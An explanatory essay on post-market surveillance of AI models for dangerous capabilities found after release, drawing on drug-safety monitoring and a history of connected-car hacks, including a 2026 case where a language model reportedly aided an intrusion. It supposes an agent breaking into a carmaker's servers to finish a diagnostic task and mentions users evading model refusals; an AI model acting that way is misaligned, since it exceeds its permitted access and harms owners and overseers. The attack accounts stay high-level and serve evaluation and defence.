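# Post-market surveillance of AI models for emergent capabilities, with the hacking of connected cars as the example

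## What post-market surveillance and emergent capabilities mean

Post-market surveillance is the organised collection and review of evidence about a product after its release, followed by action where needed. The practice comes from the regulation of medicines and medical devices. Researchers and lawmakers now apply it to general-purpose AI models, which can be used for many tasks and include the large language models behind chatbots and coding agents. They are concerned about cases where a developer tests a new model for dangerous abilities, finds nothing that would stop the release, and puts it on the market, but months later a user or researcher shows that it can do something dangerous. Here, an "emergent capability" is a dangerous ability that is discovered in a model after release and that its release tests did not show.

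The running example is a model that can break into connected cars. It is still partly hypothetical, because AI agents (models that act through software over many steps) have helped people with car-hacking tasks, but nobody has publicly shown a model compromising a production car unaided. The example concerns AI that attacks cars, not the AI in many cars that drives or helps to drive. Driving AI can also fail in ways its tests missed, but those failures involve perception and judgement on the road.

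### The surveillance loop

The World Health Organization's (WHO) *Guidance for post-market surveillance and market surveillance of medical devices* describes a set of activities by which manufacturers collect and evaluate experience with devices on the market and identify any need to act. According to WHO's slides for a 2022 meeting on the subject, the manufacturer collects user feedback, classifies it and determines whether it must be reported to the regulator, looks for the root cause, decides whether the product needs a correction, and makes any correction needed. Drug safety follows much the same sequence. *From Theory to Practice* (2025), which describes software for monitoring medicines, adds that someone must communicate the decision and then monitor its consequences, and this last step turns the sequence into a loop.

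In one turn of the loop, a researcher might report that a released model found a previously unknown flaw in a car's communications software. Evaluators then try to reproduce the result on a simulated network. If they succeed, the developer restricts the model, the carmaker repairs the software, and both check some weeks later whether the restriction still works when users phrase the request differently. The loop can fail at any stage. A report does little good if it reaches nobody with the power to act, and Stein, Bernardi and Dunlop (2024) point out in *The Role of Governments in Increasing Interconnected Post-Deployment Monitoring of AI* that incident reporting in healthcare works best when standard corrective actions follow from it.

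The legal definition in *Article 3* of the EU AI Act also rests on "experience gained from the use" of AI systems. That wording suits a hacking ability less well than a medicine, whose side effects show up in patients. The first evidence of a hacking ability may be a laboratory demonstration with no victim, and a regulator who waits for experience from use may not act until after an attack. Two kinds of evidence therefore need separate names. A capability finding is evidence that a released model can do something dangerous, before any harm has occurred. A serious incident is an event in which harm of a kind defined by law has occurred.

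*Beyond Training* (2026) argues that pharmaceutical post-market surveillance is the right model for monitoring the capabilities of deployed AI, because drug reporting systems can pick out a few severe events among many minor ones. This argument is persuasive for incidents but applies less easily to capability findings, which may come from a single specialist, with no pattern in the reports to detect. Reports may not be enough even for incidents, since *Towards Multi-Method Evaluation of AI in Health* (2026) judges that user complaints and reports of grave events are unlikely to suffice on their own for generative AI in medicine.

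Stein and colleagues divide the evidence into information on how companies build models into products, how people use those products, and the resulting impacts and incidents. Different firms hold different parts, since one company may develop a model, another run it on its servers and a third sell the application. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) uses the same division and notes that the incident databases rely on voluntary participation. Nearly all of this information comes from use, so it will contain little about an ability that nobody has used yet.

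### Why release tests miss things

*Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) describes the "unexpected capabilities problem", in which a model may acquire a dangerous ability that nobody foresaw and nobody notices, either during development or after release. The white paper had contributors from universities, policy institutes, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft. It gives several reasons for the problem. A model's overall performance tends to improve smoothly as developers enlarge it, but particular abilities sometimes improve suddenly. A general model might excel at too many tasks for anyone to test them all. Users also keep enhancing a model after its release.

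Two other problems described in the same paper make this one worse. Safeguards on a deployed model do not reliably hold, and models spread through open release, imitation or theft. A developer cannot design a safeguard against an ability it does not know about, and it cannot withdraw the model if others have copied it by the time the ability is discovered. Open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, are the hardest case because, as Stein and colleagues observe, collecting data on their use at scale is difficult when people run them on their own machines.

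Tests also cannot prove that a model lacks a capability. *AI governance challenges part 1*, from the Centre for Future Generations, gives the example of lying. If a model lies in one of a hundred tests, the tester has strong evidence that it can lie, but if it lies in none, the tester has learned only about those hundred situations. Suppose a model succeeds at a certain intrusion once in a thousand attempts. A release test of a hundred attempts will record no success about nine times in ten, yet a million users could encounter the same ability every day.

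### Four ways a capability can appear after release

In a connected car, the owner's phone app sends a request, such as unlocking the doors, to the maker's servers, which forward it to the telematics unit, the part that connects the car to the mobile network. The infotainment system, which handles the screen, navigation and phone pairing, often has its own wireless connections. Many cars have a gateway, a computer that filters messages between these connected parts and the car's internal network, the CAN bus. Electronic control units (ECUs), the small computers that run functions such as braking and door locks, exchange messages over this network. How far an intruder can get depends on where they enter. Someone who takes over one car's infotainment system may get no further if the gateway blocks them, while someone who controls the maker's servers could affect every car connected to them.

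In the simplest case, the model had the ability all along. This is called a latent capability, and bringing it out through prompts, tools, more computing power or further training is called elicitation. Anderljung and colleagues note that users found a language model became markedly better at solving problems when asked to reason step by step. In the car example, testers ask a model to look for flaws in telematics software, and it finds nothing of value. Six months later, a researcher describes the problem differently, and the model finds a serious flaw. Records of ordinary use would not reveal this capability until the new method spread. Regular re-testing with the newest elicitation methods could catch it earlier, as could a channel for outside researchers to report their findings.

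Additions around the model can have the same effect. *Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards* (Gipiškis, San Joaquin and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes a model from the system that contains it, and much of what a user can achieve depends on the system. A chatbot that can only explain how a gateway works can do more inside agent software, which gives it tools, a memory and repeated attempts at a simulated car network. A larger computing budget allows more attempts. If one attempt succeeds with probability $p$, then $k$ independent attempts produce at least one success with probability $1-(1-p)^k$. When $p$ is 1 per cent, that probability is 63 per cent for 100 attempts and over 99 per cent for 500, though the system must be able to tell when it has succeeded to make use of a success. Whoever runs the model can watch for unusual volumes of attempts and new combinations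 of tools, and evaluators can repeat old tests inside new agent software. Under a recital of the EU AI Act, monitoring of high-risk systems should, where relevant, cover their interaction with other systems, devices and software.

New capabilities can also emerge when the model itself changes. An update meant to improve programming may also make the model better at finding flaws in ECU software. A repair business may fine-tune a model (train it further on specialised data) to diagnose faults, and in doing so make it better at causing them. Updates are the easiest of these events to monitor because evaluators can compare each dated version with its predecessor. Fine-tuning on the developer's own service also leaves a record, but fine-tuning a downloaded model may leave none that the developer or a regulator could see.

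Lastly, changes in the world can make an unchanged model more or less dangerous. If a carmaker adds remote unlocking to a million vehicles that lacked it, a model that could already attack a common type of server can now open cars. Repeating the original test would not reveal this, because the score would be the same. Detecting it requires counts of connected vehicles, new remote functions and published flaws, which somebody has to compare with what evaluators know about the model. Anderljung and colleagues argue that a risk assessment should take account of society's defences, and a carmaker that repairs its telematics units makes the same model less dangerous.

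Of all these events, only updates and fine-tuning alter the model's parameters. A rule requiring new tests only when the developer ships a new version would therefore catch a bad update but miss nearly everything else. Anderljung and colleagues proposed repeating a lightweight version of the risk assessment at regular intervals, for example every three months, and before any large update. They also called for channels for incident reports and the legal and technical means to withdraw a model at short notice. They cite a survey of 51 experts, 97 per cent of whom thought that the leading laboratories should keep evaluating models for dangerous capabilities after deployment.

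Practice lagged well behind that near-consensus. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) graded the published safety policies of twelve AI companies, and nine scored 10 per cent or less on having a documented internal process for identifying new areas of risk. Meta did better than most, but its process for adding new risks starts only when a model can carry out a threat scenario from end to end. According to the review, a bar this high may miss harmful capabilities at lower levels. In the car example, a model that could get through the telematics unit but still needed a human expert at the gateway would not trigger the process.

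### The older sense of emergence

In AI research, "emergence" first had a narrower meaning. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, so nobody could have predicted it by extending the trend from the smaller models. One example is arithmetic with two- and three-digit numbers. GPT-3 models scored close to zero over several orders of magnitude of training computation, until performance jumped at 13 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training). In Google's LaMDA models, the jump came at 68 billion.

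A second example is more relevant to certifying that an ability is absent. The Word in Context benchmark tests whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. Even the largest GPT-3 model did no better than chance, and its developers plausibly suggested that the architecture or training objective might be the reason. Google's PaLM later performed above chance when scaled to 540 billion parameters, without the major architectural changes they had proposed.

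In 2023 Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* that many such jumps come from the researcher's choice of metric. Suppose the answer to an addition problem has $L$ digits and the model gets each one right with probability $p$. If the errors are independent, which is only roughly true, the whole answer is right with probability $p^L$, while the expected number of wrong digits is $L(1-p)$. If $p$ rises from 50 to 70 to 90 per cent as models grow, the expected number of errors in a five-digit answer falls evenly, from 2.5 to 1.5 to 0.5, but the share of fully correct answers rises from 3 to 17 to 59 per cent. On a chart, the second measure makes it look as if the model had suddenly learned to add. Schaeffer and colleagues found that over 92 per cent of the claimed emergent abilities in a large collection of benchmarks appeared under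 two metrics, neither of which gives credit for a nearly correct answer. When they generated more test questions, even the small GPT-3 models scored above chance at arithmetic.

Jason Wei responded to the mirage thesis in Quanta Magazine's *How Quickly Do Large Language Models Learn Unexpected Skills?*, saying that for arithmetic the right answer is all that matters. In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, Du and colleagues (2024) still found a tipping point when they used continuous metrics. In *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models*, Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci (2025) mostly side against the mirage thesis, though their survey includes evidence on both sides. One analysis they describe covered several thousand models on twelve benchmarks and found no sharp transition on any. In another, researchers trained hundreds of small models that differed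 only in their random starting point. Near the critical size, some runs acquired the ability and others did not, while the probability of success rose smoothly with scale. In *Large Language Models and Emergence*, Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell (2025) argue that performance curves cannot settle the question without evidence of a new mechanism inside the model.

A regulator does not need to wait for this debate to be settled, because release tests miss abilities either way. If the jumps are real, testers preparing a release do not know which new abilities to test for, since the previous model gave no hint of them. If the jumps come from the metric, testers who score a small number of tasks as pass or fail will record zero for an ability that is already partly there. An intrusion into a car also resembles a pass-or-fail test, because an attacker who gets past the telematics unit but fails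 at the gateway has not reached the brakes. Steady improvement at each stage could therefore produce a sudden change in what attackers achieve. The argument of Schaeffer and colleagues implies that scoring partial progress at each stage may give monitors a warning that the final result would not.

### Capability, propensity and misuse

A model's capabilities are the things a competent person can get it to do. Its propensities are the things it does without being told to. For example, an agent asked to diagnose a fault across a fleet of cars might break into the manufacturer's servers to get the data it needs. Misuse is when a person, such as a car thief, directs the model to attack.

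Capability, propensity and misuse each require different evidence. To test capability, evaluators should push the model as hard as a determined attacker would, in a cyber range, a simulated network built for testing attacks safely. To test propensity, they must give the model an ordinary task and observe what it does without intervening, preferably in conditions that it cannot tell apart from real use. Evidence of misuse comes from account records and police investigations. Confusing the three leads to false reassurance. For example, a model's refusal to attack a telematics unit is evidence about its safeguards, but the model may still be able to carry out the attack, and Anderljung and colleagues note that adversarial users have found ways around such refusals.

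Finding a capability also doesn't prove by itself that a model is a danger to the public. Anderljung and colleagues would count a capability as dangerous only if access to the model significantly raises the risk above what people could already do without it. They add that automated discovery of software flaws might eventually help defenders more than attackers, if defenders find and repair the flaws first. A carmaker's own security team may be the earliest and heaviest user of a model that can find flaws in ECU software, and its work could look much like a thief's in the usage logs.

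## Drug safety monitoring after approval

Drug regulators have dealt for decades with products that pass their tests and later prove dangerous. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approves most medicines based on trials in a few hundred to a few thousand patients. FDA's *The Public's Stake in Adverse Event Reporting* explains that serious problems can still emerge once millions of people use the product. This is largely because trials of that size can miss rare side effects, and tests of AI models can miss rare behaviors for the same reason.

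### What a clean test can rule out

If a side effect occurs in each patient independently with probability $p$, the chance that a trial of $n$ patients records no case is $(1-p)^n$. Statisticians usually take the upper limit for $p$ to be the value that makes this chance 5 per cent. Solving $(1-p)^n = 0.05$ gives $p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n}$, which is close to $3/n$ when $n$ is large, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. By this "rule of three", if an event never occurs in $n$ patients, one can be 95 per cent confident that its true rate is below about $3/n$. A trial of 3,000 patients with no case of liver failure is therefore consistent with a rate of up to about 1 in 1,000. If a million people then take the drug, a thousand of them could suffer liver failure.

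AI evaluations often involve far fewer runs than a drug trial has patients. If a model fails in all ten attempts to break into a simulated car network, its true success rate could still be as high as about 26 per cent. (With so few runs, the $3/n$ approximation is a little too high.) After 300 failures the upper bound falls to 1 per cent, which is still not very reassuring. An attack that works once in 10,000 attempts has a 97 per cent chance of never succeeding in 300 test runs, but it would succeed about 100 times in a million attempts. Evaluators would need about 30,000 runs for a 95 per cent chance of seeing it even once.

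These bounds hold only under the conditions tested. Drug trials often leave out frail patients and people who take several other medicines, who may react differently. Similarly, a model tested with only one prompt and one set of tools may behave differently with others. The rule also works best for harms that rarely happen without the drug. Heart attacks happen anyway, so a trial has to compare how often they occur in patients on the drug and in a comparison group.

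### Reports and deadlines

After approval, the oldest source of evidence is the spontaneous report, in which a patient, doctor or pharmacist who suspects that a product caused harm tells the maker or the regulator. The FDA used to process about 6 million adverse event reports a year in seven databases, covering products from vaccines to animal food. In March 2026 it began merging the databases into one.

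Drug manufacturers must report certain adverse events to the FDA, while reporting is voluntary for patients. *Postmarketing reporting of adverse drug experiences*, in the online edition of US federal regulations (eCFR), gives a manufacturer 15 calendar days to report any event that is both serious and unexpected. Serious events include deaths, hospital admissions and lasting disabilities. An event is unexpected if the drug's current label does not list it, even if a pharmacologist could have predicted it. The 15 days start when the company receives the information, and a spontaneous report does not require proof that the drug caused the event. A distributor that learns of a serious event can pass it to the manufacturer within five days instead of reporting it to the FDA.

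Less urgent events go into periodic reports, which the company files every quarter for three years after approval and then once a year. In each one, the company must analyze the urgent reports and describe what it has done in response. The FDA can withdraw a drug's approval if the company fails to keep records and report.

The definition of "unexpected" would transfer well to AI. A developer could publish a list of the dangerous abilities that its release tests found. Evidence of any ability missing from the list would then start the reporting period, and nobody would need to argue about whether experts should have foreseen it. The five-day rule could also help where one firm develops a model and another sells the application, since the seller may hear of a problem first. AI laws have begun to set their own deadlines for reporting incidents.

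A deadline only works if companies comply with it. In March 2026, the FDA warned Novo Nordisk about side effects the company might have failed to report for the active ingredient in Ozempic and Wegovy. According to PharmTech (2026), the agency cited three unreported deaths, including one suicide. PharmTech concluded that better databases would not make up for poor reporting by manufacturers.

### Finding a pattern in the reports

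Nobody can spot every pattern in millions of reports by reading them, so regulators also screen them statistically. Evans, Waller and Davis (2001), in *Use of proportional reporting ratios (PRRs) for signal generation*, worked with the UK's database of spontaneous reports, known as the Yellow Card database. The proportional reporting ratio compares the share of a drug's reports that concern a particular event with the share for all other drugs. Here is an invented example:

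| | Liver failure | All other events | Total reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| New drug | $a$ = 20 | $b$ = 480 | 500 |
| All other drugs | $c$ = 1,000 | $d$ = 99,000 | 100,000 |

$$\text{PRR} = \frac{a/(a+b)}{c/(c+d)} = \frac{20/500}{1{,}000/100{,}000} = \frac{4\%}{1\%} = 4$$

Liver failure's share of reports is four times as high for the invented drug as for other drugs. Whether this counts as a signal depends on the thresholds used. *Real-World Data on Severe Cutaneous Adverse Reactions to Drugs* requires at least three cases, a ratio of at least 2, a chi-squared statistic (which measures how far the counts depart from chance) of at least 4, and a 95 per cent confidence interval entirely above 1. The drug meets these thresholds easily, with a chi-squared of about 45 and an interval from 2.6 to 6.2. Screening many drugs and events will produce some high ratios by chance, so *A Real-World Pharmacovigilance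 Analysis of the Safety Profiles Associated with Anti-MRSA Agents* adds a statistical correction.

Screening of this kind seems to help. The European Medicines Agency ran it retrospectively on its own database to see whether it would have caught known problems sooner (EMA, *Validation of statistical signal detection procedures in eudravigilance post-authorization data*, 2010). It would have in about 54 per cent of cases, according to Applied Clinical Trials' *EudraVigilance Signal Detection Methods Help Detect Drug Safety Issues Earlier* (2010).

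A ratio of 4 does not mean that the drug makes liver failure four times as likely. *The reporting odds ratio and its advantages over the proportional reporting ratio* makes this objection and prefers an odds ratio, $ad/bc$, which is 4.1 here. But the odds ratio uses the same reports, and neither formula includes the number of people who took the drug. If a newspaper story prompts doctors to report 20 more old cases of liver failure, the PRR rises from 4 to 7.7, although the drug is no more dangerous. If patients instead send in 1,500 reports of nausea, liver failure falls to 1 per cent of the drug's reports and the PRR falls to 1, so the signal disappears even though the same number of people have liver failure.

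The FDA warns that its database contains duplicate and incomplete reports, that the information in the reports has not been verified, and that a report does not prove the product caused the event. It also says the reports cannot be used to estimate how often an event occurs. Many events never reach the agency, and FDA's *Adverse Event Reporting System* notes that a drug's time on the market and the publicity about an event both affect whether people report it. When the evidence is strong enough, the agency can change the label, restrict the drug's use, issue a warning or, in rare cases, take the product off the market.

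### Vioxx

The painkiller rofecoxib, which Merck sold as Vioxx, shows how slowly this process can work even when the evidence is good. The FDA approved it in May 1999 as a treatment for arthritis and acute pain that would be easier on the stomach than older drugs. To confirm that advantage, Merck ran a trial called VIGOR, in which 8,076 patients with rheumatoid arthritis took either Vioxx or an older painkiller, naproxen. Vioxx did cause fewer serious stomach problems, but by March 2000 Merck knew that more patients on Vioxx had had heart attacks. The final count was 20 on Vioxx and 4 on naproxen, and the article reporting the trial in November 2000 left out three of the 20.

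Merck said that naproxen protected the heart, which would make Vioxx look bad by comparison even if it was harmless. The trial had no placebo group, so its results could not show whether Merck was right. Vioxx stayed on sale, and its label did not include the heart attack findings until April 2002. The answer came from another Merck trial, APPROVe, which compared Vioxx with a placebo to test whether it could prevent growths in the bowel. Among about 2,600 patients, 46 on Vioxx had a heart attack, stroke or similar event, compared with 26 on the placebo. Merck withdrew the drug worldwide on 30 September 2004, more than five years after approval and four and a half years after the first signal.

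Spontaneous reports were poorly suited to detecting this harm. Many people with arthritis are old enough to be at risk of a heart attack anyway, so a doctor treating a heart attack had little reason to suspect the painkiller. AI-assisted car theft could go unnoticed in the same way, because thieves already steal cars electronically and the AI-assisted thefts would look like the others.

The argument over naproxen also has a close parallel in AI. A developer whose model helps testers find flaws in a telematics unit can reply that a search engine or an older model would have helped them just as much. Evaluators can answer this only if they have also tested people without the model, or with the older one, on the same task. Merck's critics waited years for a placebo comparison, which came from research designed to answer a different question.

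### What regulators gained

Vioxx led to hearings in Congress, which in 2007 passed the Food and Drug Administration Amendments Act. The Act let the FDA require companies to carry out studies and trials after approval, and let it order safety changes to labels, which it had previously had to negotiate. The Act also required the agency to build a system that would search health data for harms without waiting for reports. In May 2008, the FDA launched the Sentinel Initiative to build this system. FDA's *Update on Facilitation of Public and Sponsor Access* says the system began full-scale operation, covering at least 100 million people, in 2016, twelve years after Merck withdrew Vioxx.

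Sentinel works mainly with insurance claims. Sentinel Operations Center's *An Assessment of the Sentinel System (2022 to 2024)* (2025) explains that insurers convert their records to a common format but keep them on their own computers. The centre sends each insurer the same analysis program to run, then combines the summary results they send back and gives them to the FDA. By April 2024 the network held current data on 128.7 million people. The data include patients who took a drug and came to no harm, so they supply the denominator needed to calculate rates of harm, which spontaneous reports lack.

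The FDA recently used the two sources together. It came across a published report of an infant whose blood sugar had fallen dangerously low during treatment with nadolol, one of the heart drugs called beta-blockers. A single case could not show how common the problem was, so the agency used Sentinel to see how many children took beta-blockers and how often their blood sugar fell. It then approved a new warning on these drugs' labels.

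Sentinel has been less productive at finding harms that nobody had suspected. The Sentinel Operations Center reports that its open-ended searches, mostly on widely used new drugs, largely reproduced what the trials had already shown. Two of them produced statistically significant alerts, and the FDA closed both after an initial look. Sentinel also cannot answer many specific questions. Sentinel System (2024) cites a review of 330 safety concerns that the FDA raised between 2016 and 2021. In that review, Sentinel's main analysis system was inadequate for 197 of the concerns, often because insurance claims contain too little clinical detail. According to FDA's *Prescription Drug User Fee Act (PDUFA) Reauthorization* (2025), the 784 analyses since 2016 contributed to 12 labelling changes and one product withdrawal. That is a modest number of interventions, but an analysis that clears a drug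 of suspicion is also useful. In 17 of the studies from 2022 to 2024, the results helped the FDA decide that it did not need to act.

### How far the comparison with AI holds

Researchers in health AI have already found that methods designed for drugs don't fully suit software. Morley, Morton and colleagues (2021) point out in *Towards a framework for evaluating the safety, acceptability and efficacy* that clinical trials have traditionally tested a single intervention, such as a specific drug, whereas an AI system may update itself after its review. Merck's Vioxx was the same substance in 2004 as in 1999, so five years of evidence all concerned one product. By contrast, a general-purpose model may gain new tools within weeks and have a successor within months.

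The contrast is only partial, since doctors combine old drugs with new ones and prescribe them for new purposes. The eCFR rule allows for this by calling for the dose, the lot number and any other medicines the patient was taking. An equivalent report on an AI model would give the version, the agent software, the tools and the computing budget. Reports under the rule also cover whether the event stopped when the patient came off the drug and returned when they resumed it. Doctors can rarely repeat that test deliberately when the harm is serious, but AI evaluators can safely run the same model on a cyber range hundreds of times, with and without a particular tool. A suspected capability should therefore be easier to confirm than a suspected side effect, as long as the developer has kept that version of the model.

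A model's hacking ability is harder to suspect than a drug's side effect. A heart attack leads to a hospital visit and an insurance claim even if nobody suspects the drug, whereas an unused hacking ability leaves no record. If a thief uses a model to hack a connected car, the police may record a stolen car and never learn that a model was involved. A screen that requires at least three reports would also discard a single laboratory demonstration. The nearest equivalent in drug safety to a capability finding is therefore the result of a trial run after approval. Two such trials exposed the danger of Vioxx. The FDA's power to require these trials corresponds to a power to make developers re-test released models.

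Attackers also differ from patients in that they deliberately seek the outcome the tests are meant to rule out. The rule of three assumes that each run is a random draw, which is reasonable for side effects, but a car thief can try thousands of phrasings, keep the one that works and share it. If others can then reuse it reliably, the estimate of 100 successes in a million attempts is far too low. Drug law does cover some deliberate misuse, since the reporting rule counts overdose and abuse as adverse events, but people who abuse a drug are seldom looking for new ways to harm others.

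Attackers also complicate publication. The FDA's new database publishes reports in real time, and a patient who reads about liver failure can ask a doctor for a different drug. But a public report that a certain AI model can unlock a certain make of car would reach thieves as well as owners, possibly before the carmaker has fixed the flaw. A reporting system for AI capabilities would therefore need a confidential stage, which drug reporting mostly lacks.

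A drug company knows how many packets it has shipped, but not who took the tablets or what happened next. An AI developer that runs a model on its own servers can log the requests and the model's replies. It can then count failed attempts as well as successful ones, and so estimate the rates that spontaneous reports cannot provide. A regulator might use such logs without collecting private conversations by following Sentinel's design, sending the same query to every developer and receiving only the totals. The logs would have gaps like those in insurance claims, because they seldom show who the user is or whether an attack worked on a real car, and they would not cover open-weight models that people run themselves.

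## How connected cars have been compromised, 2015 to 2026

To judge what an AI model adds to car hacking, evaluators need to know what skilled people have done without one. Security researchers have published attacks on connected cars for more than a decade, and some of their accounts describe how they got in, how long it took and what they could control. They worked on cars they had bought, rented or borrowed, so their results show what is possible but not how often criminals hack cars.

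### The Jeep Cherokee

In July 2015, Charlie Miller, a security engineer at Twitter, and Chris Valasek of the security firm IOActive took over a Jeep Cherokee while a reporter from Wired was driving it on a highway. Fortune (2015) reported that the pair had spent a year researching the defences of connected vehicles, and that their software could reach the dashboard functions, steering, brakes and transmission from a distant laptop. They got in through the touch-screen infotainment system, according to Scientific American's *Recall Shows That a Hack Attack on Car Controls Is a Credible Threat*. They cut the transmission and later disabled the brakes, and the Jeep ended up in a ditch.

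Researchers had been sending messages over cars' CAN buses since 2010, but critics objected that an attacker would need close physical access. Valasek and Miller (2015) answered this objection in *Remote Exploitation of an Unaltered Passenger Vehicle* by remotely attacking an unmodified Jeep Cherokee. According to CERT/CC, a US centre that coordinates reports of software flaws, a 2011 paper had already described remote control of physical functions.

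The attack had to get through several parts of the car. Some of the infotainment systems accepted connections over Sprint's mobile network, so anyone on that network could try to reach them. The infotainment system could not send commands to the brakes directly, so the researchers had to alter the firmware (built-in software) of a chip that linked it to the CAN bus. They also had to work out which messages the ECUs would act on. CERT/CC notes that the vehicles' safety systems mitigated but did not completely prevent this type of attack. Above about 5 mph, for instance, those systems blocked remote attempts to jerk the steering wheel or slam on the brakes.

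The demonstration led Fiat Chrysler to recall 1.4 million vehicles, as eWeek's *Researchers Demo How They Hacked a Jeep Remotely* (2015) reported. (A biography of Valasek in USENIX's *Ten Years After the Jeep Hack*, the notice for a talk by the two men, gives 1.5 million.)

A year later they found a way around some of the speed limits on their attacks. Engadget's *Jeep hackers return to take over your steering wheel* (2016) describes how they could apply the parking brake, interfere with the cruise control and turn the steering wheel by 180 degrees while the car was moving. They used the same model of Jeep without the security patch. Fiat Chrysler replied that they had shown no new way to get into the car remotely, and that their methods were costly, slow and dependent on extensive expertise. This was a reasonable defence in 2016, but it relied on the attackers' limits, so an AI model that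 supplied some of the expertise would weaken it even if nothing in the car changed.

### Attacks through the makers' servers

Many later researchers attacked the carmaker's servers, which are authorized to send commands to the car, instead of the car itself. Sam Curry, a security researcher, and a group of friends spent a few months looking for flaws in these servers across the industry. Curry's *Web Hackers vs. The Auto Industry* lists Kia, Honda, Nissan and other makes whose cars they could locate, unlock and start knowing only the vehicle identification number. They estimated that the flaws they found at more than a dozen companies had exposed 15.5 million vehicles.

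About two years later the group looked for flaws again, beginning with Kia. Curry explains in *Hacking Kia* that they got in through a dealer website that did not properly check who was a dealer. Starting from a number plate, they could take control of a car's account in about 30 seconds. They could then locate, unlock and start the car and, on some models, use its cameras, all without the owner being notified. An attacker could have unlocked every model that the researchers list for 2022 to 2025, but could only have located many of the older ones, and some were not affected. The group reported the flaw on 11 June 2024 and sent four reminders. On 14 August, about nine weeks after the report, Kia replied that it had fixed the flaw and confirmed that nobody had used it maliciously.

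Subaru responded much faster. Curry had borrowed his mother's Impreza, and when the phone app held up well in his tests, he and Shubham Shah looked for websites used by Subaru staff. They found an administration portal with a faulty password reset and took over an employee's account within about a day. Curry says in *Hacking Subaru* that this gave them access to all Subaru's connected cars in the United States, Canada and Japan. They could unlock and start a car, and retrieve a year of its past locations, accurate to within five metres. They retrieved 1,600 locations for his mother's car. The pair reported the flaw just before midnight on 20 November 2024, and Subaru had fixed it 16 hours later.

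Curry points out that an employee in Texas can look up the billing details of a car owner in California without setting off an alarm, because that is part of the job. An intruder using the employee's account would leave records that look like customer service. In both cases the carmaker learned of the flaw from outsiders who chose to report it.

Dealers' systems remained a weak point. *How I hacked over 1,000 car dealerships across the US* (Eaton, 2025) describes new flaws in another large carmaker's central dealer platform.

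The cybersecurity company Kaspersky came closer to a car's driving controls in an audit presented in 2025. ohsem.me (2025) reports that the auditors used a zero-day in a contractor's public web application to reach one unnamed manufacturer's telematics system and, through it, all of the manufacturer's connected vehicles. Attackers could then have forced a gear shift or switched off the engine while someone was driving. The auditors also found weak passwords, no two-factor login and poor separation between networks, according to Highways News' *Kaspersky uncovers vehicle telematics flaws that could let hackers take control*. If the finding is accurate, this is the most serious of the server attacks, because it combines access to a whole fleet with control of cars on the road. However, these reports describe only what attackers could do, while Miller and Valasek carried out their attack on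 a car on a highway.

### Shah and Curry's work of 2026

In November 2026, Shah and Curry published two write-ups about carmakers they had agreed not to name. Infosecurity Magazine's *Default Admin Password Let Researchers Unlock and Start Cars* reports that, in the attack on the US systems, an administration console on the customer login servers still accepted its default password. Cybernews' *Two carmakers hacked using default “admin” password* reports that the researchers could take over any customer account on those servers and gain the same remote access as the owner's app. They confirmed this by unlocking and starting a test car with its owner standing beside it. Changing the account's login details did not log the owner out, and the researchers could divert notifications away from the owner's phone, so a victim would have had little reason to suspect anything. The carmakers fixed the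 problem about two hours after the researchers reported it.

Shah's companion post covers an Australian system he studied in July 2026. iTnews' *Admin creds left in carmaker app opened doors to vehicles* explains that the carmaker had left administrator credentials inside the Android app it gave to every customer. Starting from a number plate, the researchers could unlock, start and stop a car. iTnews describes one carmaker with two brands and says it fixed the flaw within hours, while Infosecurity Magazine counts two carmakers and notes that Shah's post gives no date for an Australian fix. Neither post says whether the researchers checked for malicious use.

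The researchers had some help from AI in the Australian attack. Tom's Hardware's *All net-connected vehicles from two major automakers allowed hackers to remotely unlock doors* reports that they used OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra to guess addresses on the server until it found an unprotected one, which let them replace any user's password. Melablog's Italian report *Dalle targhe allo sblocco dell'auto* says that Shah used language-model tools to study the source code of the login software. Both accounts are second-hand, and they may describe the same step.

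How much the model added to what attackers could already do depends on which account is closer to the truth. If it only guessed addresses, it added little, since Curry had used an ordinary guessing program to find a revealing file within minutes during the Subaru work. If it read a large body of unfamiliar code and worked out where it was weak, it did a job that normally takes an expert. Either way, people chose the target, found the credentials, put the steps together and tested the result on a car. Curry's write-ups of the Kia and Subaru attacks do not mention AI tools.

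Shah told iTnews, "Not sure how many other people would find this chain!" He may well be right, since the attack depended on several separate mistakes and he and Curry are unusually experienced. But a flaw that is safe only because few people have the skill and patience to find it becomes less safe as AI models get better at finding such flaws.

### A contest for new attacks

These cases come from a handful of researchers, who could find flaws only in the parts they examined, so the cases cannot show which parts of connected cars are weakest overall. A website is easier to examine than a braking ECU, which may partly explain why so many of the attacks went through websites and apps.

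In the Pwn2Own Automotive contest, teams earn prizes for new attacks on car electronics. Zero Day Initiative's *Pwn2Own Automotive 2026* (2026) records 37 zero-days and $516,500 in prizes on the first day, or about $14,000 per flaw. One team earned $20,000 for gaining full control of an Alpine infotainment unit, while another failed to get its attack on a Kenwood unit working in the time allowed.

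The contest shows that specialists can still find many flaws in products already on sale, but not that they could have taken over 37 cars. An attacker who controls an infotainment unit on a bench has completed perhaps the first stage of what Miller and Valasek did, and still has to reach the ECUs. The published failures are useful because ordinary vulnerability reports rarely mention failed attempts. Even with these failures included, the results don't give an overall success rate, because teams usually prepare their attacks beforehand.

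### Unlocking a car, controlling it and reaching a fleet

These attacks pose very different dangers, though news reports often describe any of them as taking control of a car. Someone who takes over an owner's account can track the owner's movements, open the car and perhaps steal from it, while someone who can send messages to the brakes or transmission can cause a crash. Curry and his colleagues did not report stopping a car on the road, although several of the server attacks included a remote "engine stop". In the 2026 test, Shah stopped an engine that he had started remotely, with the owner beside the vehicle.

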